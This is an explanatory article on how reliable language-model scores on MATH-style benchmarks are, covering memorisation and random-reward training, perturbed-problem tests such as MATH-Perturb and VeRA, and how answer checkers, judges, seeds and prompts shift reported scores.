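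A low starting score also explains part of the puzzle. Wu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.6 percent with its official chat format and at 72.2 percent with plain text. Training with random rewards raised it to 70.8 percent, slightly below the plain-text score, while correct rewards raised it to about 6 points above that score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the random-reward experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in a series of reinforcement learning papers, including the random-reward paper, with official releases and standardised evaluations, and found discrepancies.

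That still leaves the question of what the model was doing when it scored 72 percent, and why random training brought that out.

### Freshly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might have memorised the test, so that training with random rewards only helped it retrieve the answers. Or it might be good at mathematics, so that even noisy training brought out its ability. If the second explanation is right, random rewards should also work on problems that the model cannot have seen before.

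They therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. There are 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

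and the answer is 8586.00036544592.

Few responses would match such an answer to the last decimal, and a model that almost never earns a reward learns little. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. For a response a and a true answer b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, a response of 8586 earns almost the full reward, and 8587 earns about 0.5.

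They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems. The results depended on the reward:

- With correct rewards, it improved steadily. It ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, so it was doing more than choosing among answers it could already produce.
- With random rewards, training was unstable. There were small gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the answer format, and these faded on ten-step problems.
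- With inverted rewards, which pay for wrong answers and not for right ones, performance collapsed quickly.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, and never passed its own best of 16.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from memory rather than mathematical strength. The experiment supports this, but RandomCalculation is a different kind of test from MATH-500 as well as a newer one. Its problems are long decimal calculations with no words to interpret and no method to choose. Random training could strengthen a habit the model already has that helps with competition problems but not with this kind of arithmetic. A better test would use new problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500.

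### Recall or a habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues proposed that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards, clipping made it use more often a good method it already knew, which was writing Python code. Before this training, the model wrote code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 solutions. It couldn't run the code, so it also wrote the output it expected. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. The training raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6 percent.

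To check that code was a cause of the higher score, Shao and colleagues made the model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without any training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. They also ran the training with no reward for responses containing Python. The gain from rewarding any boxed answer then disappeared, but the gain from rewarding wrong answers stayed as large as before on MATH-500. Code therefore can't be the only habit involved. They present it as a case study and identify avoiding repetition as another habit.

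The memory and habit explanations both rely on clipping, and both are consistent with Qwen2.5 having read MATH problems. They differ in what the training is supposed to strengthen. Recalled answers help only with problems the model has already seen, while a good habit should also help with new ones. Shao and colleagues' own AIME results therefore give some support to the memory explanation. Random and wrong rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points on the 2024 contest, but on the 2025 contest every reward except the correct one changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This evidence is limited because each contest has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain amounts to three problems.

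Other evidence suggests that the model relies on a learned habit. Shao and colleagues note that its accuracy holds up on familiar problems with changed numbers, which memorised answers could not explain. They suspect that its training data contained many solutions written in code.

If so, the two accounts overlap, because a memorized solution can take the form of code. Wu and colleagues give an example from AIME 2024, a problem that asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers that add up to 300 and satisfy a second equation. Given the opening words, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem, proposed a Python program to try the possible values, and gave the output as 601, which is correct. There are about 45,000 triples to check and the model ran no code, so the number almost certainly came from memory.

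Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They took 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had failed before training with uninformative rewards and solved afterwards. They used a detector trained to recognise leaked problems from the model's internal activity, and weakened a small set of neurons whenever it fired. The detector fired on 79 of the 128 problems, and the model then failed 19 that it had been solving. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

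This is the most direct evidence that some of the gains depend on recall, but it covers only 15 percent of them. The test is also biased towards finding an effect, because the trained model had solved all 128 problems and any disturbance could only lower its score. Yan and colleagues stress that scores on new problems did not change, but the detector never fired on those problems, so the scores could not have changed. In a separate, more reassuring experiment, they restored some of the middle layers to their state before training. Accuracy on leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98 to 86 percent, but it barely changed on problems that the training had not affected.

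Yan and colleagues also found a small gain on LiveMathBench after training with uninformative rewards, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest that the model had learned to lay out its solutions better, an explanation that involves neither recall nor code.

Later experiments make it harder to blame contamination for every such gain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards improved Llama models and QwQ, another Qwen model. They also dispute the clipping explanation, since their calculations show that clipping's direct effect is too small to teach the model anything. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, although Llama almost never wrote code before or after training.

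*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens. Each string followed an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, and coin tosses decided the rewards. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent. The gain depended on including the instruction. The training included no real problems, so it must have strengthened a general way of responding to mathematical questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

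*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, calls the cause of the gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It does find agreement that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues similarly warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect any improvement in capability.

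### How many points memory is worth

The partial-prompt test establishes that Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH-500, whatever the cause of the random-reward gains. It gives a rough minimum for the share of problems that leaked, but it doesn't show how many points the leak added to the score. As with HumanEval, that depends on how many of the leaked problems the model would have solved anyway, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose the leaked problems are the 54.6 percent that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete, and that it solves them all. The leak added about 27 points if the model would have solved half of them without it, and less than 3 if it would have solved 95 percent.

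A model that scores 98 percent on MATH-500 may have memorised every problem and still be able to solve nearly all of them without relying on memory. The Qwen2.5 results also don't show that OpenAI's or Google's models have memorised any of the test. Yan and colleagues repeated the partial-prompt test on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B and found no memorisation in either.

A low completion rate, however, doesn't prove that a model never trained on the problems. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the 8-billion-parameter base model, which has no chat training, completed 32.0 percent of them. The chat version completed 5.8 percent, hardly more than Llama. Chat training may have erased the memorized problems, or it may just have made the model less likely to continue a user's text. The prompt format also affects the results.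 Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6 percent of partial problems correctly without the official chat format, but only 20.2 percent with it. Most people can use the leading commercial models only as chat assistants, and this test is least likely to detect a leak in that setting.

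## MATH-Perturb: changing the problems slightly

Changing a problem and checking whether the model still solves it is a more widely usable test than asking the model to finish a partly shown problem, which works badly on chat assistants. A model that got the original right only by memorizing its answer should fail when the answer changes.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote a simple and a hard variant of each of 279 problems from level 5, the hardest level in MATH. The method that solves the original problem still works on the simple variant but not on the hard one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from September 2024, scored 16.49 points lower on the hard variants than on the simple ones, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.90 points lower.

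### One problem in three versions

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are sitting in consecutive seats. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three people, and ten of these give three people in consecutive seats, one for each possible middle person, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

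A simple variant, invented here for illustration, would seat twelve people instead of ten. The same two counts then give 12/220, or 3/55.

The hard variant in the dataset keeps the ten people but has the three speak in a specific order. The task is to find the probability that the second speaker sat next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices of speakers. The second speaker must sit between the other two, which gives ten choices of seat and two ways to place the neighbours, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. In one attempt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that all three must sit together, but it ignored the order and answered 1/12.

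The old method is still useful here, because multiplying 1/12 by 1/3, the chance that the middle person speaks second, also gives 1/36. Whether a change makes the original method fail is therefore partly a matter of judgment.

Other hard variants change the problem more. The twelve annotators, all PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds, raised the degree of a polynomial, made a number too large for checking cases one by one, or removed a symmetry that had made the problem easy. For the simple variants, they mostly changed numbers. In both sets, they had to edit as little as possible and make sure that the answer changed. The wording stayed so close to the original that when a hard variant was used as the query in an embedding search, its own original nearly always ranked first among the 279 original problems.

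A second annotator checked every answer. The researchers also reviewed every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key and found the key correct each time, so errors in the key are unlikely to explain that model's drop in accuracy.

### Results by model

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without tools, because a short search program can solve many of the problems. The table shows nine of the models.

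| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Fall from simple to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 12.9 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 19.7 |
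| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 21.5 |

All 18 models did worst on the hard variants. Between the original problems and the hard variants, o1-mini's score fell 15.8 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's fell 14.3. The three reasoning models at the top of the table lost 14 to 16 points, while GPT-4o lost 28.

### Remembered answers

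A drop in accuracy on the changed problems could mean that the model had memorized the originals or that the new problems are harder. A model that has memorized a problem may repeat the old answer, or it may apply the old method where it no longer works.

The simple variants are a good test for remembered answers because they have new answers but can be solved by the same method as the originals. A model that relied on recalled answers should do much worse on the variants. o1-mini solved 263 originals and 265 simple variants, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 258 originals and 254 simple variants.

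Of the 279 originals, 164 come from MATH's training set, which developers are free to use, and 115 come from the test set. The average score of the 18 models falls from 55.9 percent on the training problems to 51.7 percent on their simple variants. On the test problems, it barely changes, from 51.2 percent to 51.1 percent. Remembered answers raised the score of an older model, MetaMath-13B, which solved 32.3 percent of the training originals but only 7.3 percent of their simple variants.

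This result helps show how much memory raises scores, which the half-shown problems did not. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of MATH-500 from memory. Its chat version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solved 67 of the 115 test originals and 62 of their simple variants. The five-problem difference is within sampling error, so recognising a problem's text seems to have added few points to this model's score.

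### Misapplied methods or harder problems

Models score lower on the hard variants than on the simple ones, and remembered answers can't explain the gap because both sets have new answers. Huang and colleagues attribute part of it to what they call a new form of memorisation, in which a model applies a learned technique without checking that it still fits. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes similar behaviour in reasoning models, which forced easy problems into familiar, more complicated templates.

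To estimate how common this is, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They blamed memorisation for 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude's. With only 20 cases, the figure for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 61 percent. o1-mini failed 56 hard variants after solving the original or the simple variant. If memorisation caused 40 percent of those failures, it would account for about 22 problems, or 8 points, which is half of the model's fall. By that estimate, much of the fall comes from ordinary mistakes on harder problems.

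Some of the errors they put down to memory could also have another cause. One original asks for all integers n that satisfy

⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The only solution is 5. The hard variant changes n²/4 to n²/9 and n/2 to n/3, and asks for the smallest n. o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13, then gave both as its answer instead of just 10. Huang and colleagues think it was answering the original question. But someone who had never seen the original could make the same slip, and o1-mini made it in only 5 of 20 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the seating problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and only three of those failures were the mistake described above.

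Models rarely gave the original problem's answer to the modified problem. This accounted for 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard variants, 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61, and less than a tenth of the errors for most other models. The text of the solutions almost always differed from the original too.

There is a strong case that the hard variants are more difficult, because the annotators were told to write problems that need more advanced skills. Huang and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign of this greater difficulty, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the changes make the problems somewhat more complex. MATH-Perturb includes no human scores for comparison. If students who had never seen the originals also did 16 points worse on the hard variants, difficulty could explain the models' drop without memorization.

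Comparing the training and test problems gives a rough check on whether familiarity with particular originals misled the models. If it did, accuracy should fall more on the training problems, which the models are more likely to have been trained on. On average, accuracy falls by 16.8 points from the simple to the hard versions of the training problems, and by 18.1 points for the test problems. This suggests that the cause is difficulty, or habits that apply to competition problems in general. The evidence is weak, however, because the test problems have been public just as long.

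### Giving the model the original first

Huang and colleagues also showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking it to solve a variant. This helped nearly every model on the simple variants, as expected, since the same steps still work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58.4 to 83.2 percent.

On the hard variants, the example helped with some problems and hurt with others. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 57 problems it had failed without it and failed 27 it had solved. For o1-mini, both numbers were 24, so its score stayed at 78.5 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that the example led the models to copy a method that no longer worked.

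Some of those answers would have changed anyway, since o1-mini can solve a problem in one attempt and fail it in the next. The study did not run the test a second time without the example, so the number is unknown. The example did little harm overall. With it, 12 of the 18 models scored higher on the hard variants, three scored the same and three scored lower. An unrelated example from the same subject was less useful to o1-mini, which scored 76.0 percent with it.

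### Variants from templates and altered HumanEval problems

Writing variants by hand limits a benchmark to a few hundred fixed problems, which can also leak. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) instead turned part of MATH into templates whose numbers can change. They found that leading models lost 58 to 80 percent of their original score on the new versions. These are relative losses, so a model that fell from 50 to 20 percent would have lost 60 percent.

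GPT-4 Turbo lost only 3 percent of its score on MATH-Perturb's simple variants, which change the problems in much the same way as the earlier study by Srivastava and colleagues. Huang and colleagues see the smaller losses as progress, since the best model in the earlier study was GPT-4. But GPT-4 Turbo is closely related to GPT-4, so differences in method probably matter too. Srivastava and colleagues had warned that better prompting would shrink the gaps they measured.

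*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduced EvoEval, a set of coding problems that a language model rewrote from existing ones. Across 51 models, performance averaged 39.4 percent lower than on standard benchmarks such as HumanEval, and the models' ranking changed drastically. The rewriting moved the problems into new domains, so this drop, too, combines the effects of lower familiarity and greater difficulty.

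### Models of late 2025 and 2026

The newest model in the MATH-Perturb table dates from December 2024, so its figures are out of date. Results from other sets of altered problems suggest that the best newer models handle most small changes well, but still lose many points when the numbers change in well-known competition problems.

Rewording has almost no effect on the strongest models. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than one percent on reworded problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems, for example by laying it out in a winding path. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while open models did much worse. However, a model can still use a memorized answer in these tests because the mathematics stays the same.

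Other tests change problems in ways that can change the answer. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) gave short programs new inputs, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4 percent on them, compared with 99.1 percent on the original inputs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) changed numbers, reworded questions and added irrelevant details to make a benchmark of 400 olympiad problems. Every model it compared did worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

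The most informative study is *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), because it includes the kind of difficulty control that MATH-Perturb lacks. *VeRA* uses a language model to turn each problem into a template, along with one program that picks new numbers and another that computes the answer. One AIME problem gives a triangle's circumradius, 13, and inradius, 6, and asks for the product of two sides. The answer program has to return the known answer, 468, before the template can be used. With radii of 14 and 5, the answer becomes 420.

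Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models, mostly from late 2025, on four sets of problems. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as the AIME but much less widely used.

| Problems | Original | New numbers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 |

If the rewriting had made problems harder, the Beyond-AIME score should also have fallen. Scores fell sharply only on hard problems that had circulated widely, and they fell twice as far on the older contest. GPT-5.1 lost 16.7 points on AIME 2024 and 0.4 on AIME 2025. This is good evidence that familiarity with the original problems had raised the scores on them.

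It is not conclusive, because each contest has only 30 problems and the study's confidence intervals cover variation between models, not between problems. Changing the numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. For example, one version of the triangle problem has the answer 11,748, while real AIME answers never exceed 999.

Models also still misapply methods. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that treated a grid as square because the original grid was square. In another failure, it stopped after four cases, as the original solution did, even though the new numbers required more.

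Cheng and colleagues also made variants that change the calculation itself, for example by replacing a right angle in the triangle problem with a 60-degree angle. For newer models, these are the closest equivalent to MATH-Perturb's hard variants. On 14 problems from AIME 2024, the average score fell from 84.9 to 68.7 percent, slightly below the 70.3 percent average on the full contest when only the numbers changed. The average rose from 58.3 to 59.5 percent on Beyond-AIME and from 31.8 to 44.6 percent on AMO-Bench, a set of very hard olympiad problems.

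Models that blindly reused old methods should have done worse on all three sets. Scores rose on AMO-Bench probably because the new problems were easier, since the process keeps only those whose answers a program can compute and a language model can check. Changing the method a problem requires can therefore raise or lower scores depending on how hard the new problem is, which also makes the drops in MATH-Perturb hard to interpret.

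## Math-Verify and other answer checkers: how marking moves MATH scores

The choice of answer checker can change a model's MATH score a great deal, even when the solutions stay the same. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports an extreme case with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model wrote eight solutions to each MATH-500 problem, and three checkers each marked all 4,000 solutions. The resulting scores were 18.55, 78.15 and 96.35 percent.

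A checker can mark a correct answer wrong (a false fail) or a wrong answer correct (a false pass). Rule-based checkers make mostly false fails on MATH, so they tend to lower scores. Language models used as judges are more likely to accept wrong answers, though the best recent ones rarely do.

### From a model's output to a mark

Most rule-based checkers find the final answer, put it into a standard form and compare it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a free program that many evaluators use, works like this:

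1. It searches the output for an answer, trying the most specific formats first and the loosest last. If a format occurs several times, it takes the last occurrence.
2. It removes spaces and units, repairs common LaTeX slips, and converts the answer into an expression for SymPy, a Python library for algebra.
3. It compares the two answers as text, then as expressions, so that a + b matches b + a. If they still differ, it compares their numerical values to a set precision and checks whether one minus the other simplifies to zero.

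If the reference is 1/2 and the model wrote 0.5, the texts differ, but the answer passes because 0.5 − 1/2 is zero. MATH's original checker has a special rule for this pair, but no list of rules can cover every way of writing the same number. The table shows how plain text comparison and Math-Verify mark some other pairs.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | As text | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
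| √8 | 2√2 | fail | pass |
| (x − 1)² | x² − 2x + 1 | fail | pass |
| {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | fail | pass |
| 1 < x < 2 | the interval (1, 2) | fail | pass |
| the interval (1, 2) | 1 < x < 2 | fail | fail |

The last two rows contain the same pair in opposite order. Math-Verify rejects an inequality when the reference answer is an interval, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise pass by copying it from the question. This rule also wrongly fails a model that solved the problem but wrote the result as an inequality.

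More tolerance can also produce false passes. If the problem was to factor x² − 2x + 1, a model that only repeated the expression would pass the check in the second row. Order causes a similar problem, because the solutions "1, 3" and "3, 1" are the same set, but the points (1, 3) and (3, 1) are different. Dropping units is right when the reference answer is 10 and the model's answer is 10 cm. But a checker that drops every unit would also accept 10 metres for 10 centimetres and reject 180 minutes for 3 hours.

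Answer checkers sometimes mark correct answers wrong because of trivial details. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example in which the reference answer was (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, +∞) and the model left out the plus sign before the infinity.

An evaluator can give a language model the reference answer and the model's answer, and sometimes the question, and ask whether the answers match, instead of writing more rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this helps. A rule-based checker marked 45° wrong because the reference answer was π/4, but a small language model converted the degrees to radians and accepted it.

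### The Open LLM Leaderboard, marked again

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked thousands of openly available models, and one of its tests consisted of 1,324 level 5 problems from MATH. The prompt contained five solved examples, each ending with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The checker looked for an answer in exactly that sentence.

Users noticed that some strong models had oddly low scores. In a post on the leaderboard's forum, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked about a large gap between the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-72B. The staff replied that chat versions did not follow the format of the examples.

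In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the checker with Math-Verify and marked all 3,751 submitted models again. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists faults at every step of the old procedure:

- It found no answer in "So it's 1/9" or in a boxed 5, because the required sentence was missing.
- It could not read "100%", a matrix or the interval (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞). It read the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, as just 0.
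- It rejected 0.333333 for 1/3, and "k = 1" for 1.

With Math-Verify, the average model was credited with 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points on average, probably because algebra answers are often sets of solutions. A few models gained almost 90 points on an algebra subset.

The gains varied widely between models, so the ranking changed. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places on the MATH test, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

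The test was supposed to measure mathematics, but the old scores also depended on whether a model used the required ending, which made them a poor measure of either skill. One could still argue that they were fair, since a model that ignores five examples of that ending has failed to follow the prompt.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, only about 0.1 percent of the MATH answers that Math-Verify accepted were wrong. That is better evidence of the checker's accuracy than higher scores alone, because a checker that accepted every answer would raise scores even more.

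### One set of solutions under three checkers

The Qwen3 experiment separates the effect of finding the answer from the effect of comparing it. The prompt told the models to end with a line of the form "Answer: X", but Alibaba had trained them to put answers in a box, and they often gave only the box. The experiment used three checkers. The strictest read only the "Answer:" line and compared it as text, the second also looked for a box but still compared text, and the third was Math-Verify.

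The author also trained both models to write shorter solutions, and marked the trained versions in the same way.

| Checker | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 8B after training | 14B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, text comparison | 18.55 | 35.05 | 84.97 | 84.17 |
| Line or box, text comparison | 78.15 | 71.73 | 85.70 | 84.55 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 94.53 | 93.00 | 91.00 |

For Qwen3-8B, reading the answer from the box added 59.6 points, and replacing text comparison with Math-Verify added another 18.2. On AIME problems, where every answer is a whole number, switching to Math-Verify added only 1 to 4 points. This fits the explanation that most of the 18 points came from different ways of writing the same expression.

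Which model scores higher also depends on the checker. The larger model leads by 16.5 points under the strictest checker but trails under the other two. The training appears to raise the smaller model's score by 66 points under the strictest checker and lower it by 3 points under Math-Verify.

Even the small loss came mostly from marking. The trained models often wrote an "Answer:" line without a box, and Math-Verify could read such a line only if it held a number or simple arithmetic. A second pass that boxed the content of the line recovered 129 of the smaller model's 4,000 solutions, which raised its score to about 96.2 percent, almost the same as before training.

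### How often checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues measured the errors of rule-based checkers and model judges on answers from one strong open model. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct after two people checked 1,000 of them and closely agreed. The table gives results for MATH and Skywork-OR1, a harder set of problems. The general-verifier is a small model trained specifically to compare answers.

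| Checker | Correct answers rejected, MATH | Correct answers rejected, Skywork-OR1 | Accepted answers that were wrong, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching (verl) | 8% | 22% | about 0% |
| Math-Verify | 4.9% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 4.6% | 12.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as judge | 22.0% | 27.9% | 0.9% |
| general-verifier | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

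The best arrangement is to have the model check only the answers that Math-Verify has rejected. Rules then handle the easy cases, and the model identifies correct answers written in unusual forms.

The last column makes the judges look stricter than they are, because a judge has few chances to accept a wrong answer when nearly all the answers are correct. The share of wrong answers that a judge accepts is more useful. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that measured this on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. Even so, if 95 percent of the answers were correct, only about 2 percent of those the model judge accepted would be wrong.

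The effect on a score depends on how good the tested model is. If the model really solves a share s of the problems, and the checker has a false-fail rate f and a false-pass rate g, the marked score is

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

With the rates from MATH-500, and assuming that they are the same for every model, two very different models would be marked as follows:

| Problems really solved | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
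|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.9 | 48.7 |
| 95% | 85.1 | 81.3 |

The judge raises the weak model's score by almost 19 points and lowers the strong model's by almost 14. False passes and false fails cancel at a true score of s = g/(f + g), which is about 67 percent here. Near the ceiling, false fails matter much more because the model gives few wrong answers that could be accepted. A perfect model could score only 89.6 percent with this rule-based checker, so a published score of 98 percent must have come from a checker that makes fewer false fails on that model's answers.

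Such a judge also shrinks the gaps between models. Two models that solve 85 and 95 percent of the problems would score only 5 points apart.

Other studies also suggest that small judges err toward leniency. In *SLMJury* (2026), false passes made up between 60 and 65 percent of the errors for the three best judges. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge with a strict symbolic checker on 400 responses. The judge accepted 59 that the checker rejected, and the reverse never happened. The paper attributes this to the judge giving credit for unfinished work.

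A judge that disagrees with a strict checker may still be right. In the same paper, a much stronger model, GPT-5.5, accepted some responses that the checker rejected. In about 68 percent of these, either the answer was correct but in a form the checker could not handle, or the reference answer was defective.

Strong language-model judges now make few mistakes when they only have to compare short answers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a GPT-5 judge and exact matching gave the same verdict on 99.31 percent of 70,431 responses to exam problems with whole-number answers. The judge was more lenient in 351 of the disagreements and stricter in 132. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, stopped using its SymPy checker in August 2026 because it kept failing on harder problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that the language model MathArena uses instead agrees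 with the true verdict on 99.65 percent of past responses.

Rule-based checkers remain sensitive to their settings. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change the meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. The most tolerant of four set-ups accepted 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Math-Verify accepted 79.9 percent when set to read LaTeX and 53.8 percent when set to read only plain expressions. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of its failures in the LaTeX setting. These figures show how much marking can depend on a setting that papers seldom report, though they are not error rates for real scores, because models don't add stray full stops to every answer.

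Xin also found that one of the set-ups marks some wrong answers as correct. It accepts any number within 0.01 percent of the reference, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Few MATH answers are that large, but the error would be hard to notice in a total score.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) recommends putting the reference answer in a LaTeX box before giving it to Math-Verify, because parsing it directly can change the expression.

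### Prompt, sampling and output length

Before running a checker, the evaluator has already made choices that affect the score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied these choices in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, testing nine small reasoning models on MATH-500 and two short contests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems).

They first changed only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices as it writes. Over 20 runs, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. Scores on MATH-500 varied much less because it has far more problems. The table shows averages and standard deviations from the study's final comparison, which used three runs on MATH-500 and ten on AIME 2024.

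| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 28.7 ± 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 28.9 ± 6.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 37.0 ± 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 94.1 ± 0.3 | 52.3 ± 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base version | 51.7 ± 5.5 | 11.3 ± 3.6 |

The standard deviation on MATH-500 was below 2 points for most models, though not for the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Three runs are too few to measure the standard deviation well.

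Noise of this size can look like progress. Open-RS1 and two related models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B. Their developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several contests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the starting model. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, did improve on several benchmarks.

Other settings had effects of a similar size:

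- Temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Higher values gave better peak scores but less stable ones.
- Top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely next tokens, moved accuracy by up to 8 points.
- Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.
- Changing the evaluation software usually made a difference of 1 or 2 points, but one model scored 22.2 on AIME 2024 with one program and 17.7 with another.

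A limit on output length can also lower a score, because a response may be cut off before it reaches a final answer. Responses that came close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. But even among finished responses, longer ones were wrong more often, probably because models write more on problems that are hard for them, so some long responses would still be wrong under a higher limit.

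The prompt can matter more than any of these settings on MATH-500. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored more than 20 points higher without the official chat format. Hochlehnert and colleagues report 64.3 percent, which lies between those two scores. Chat-trained models, by contrast, do worse without their usual format.

### Majority voting and code tools

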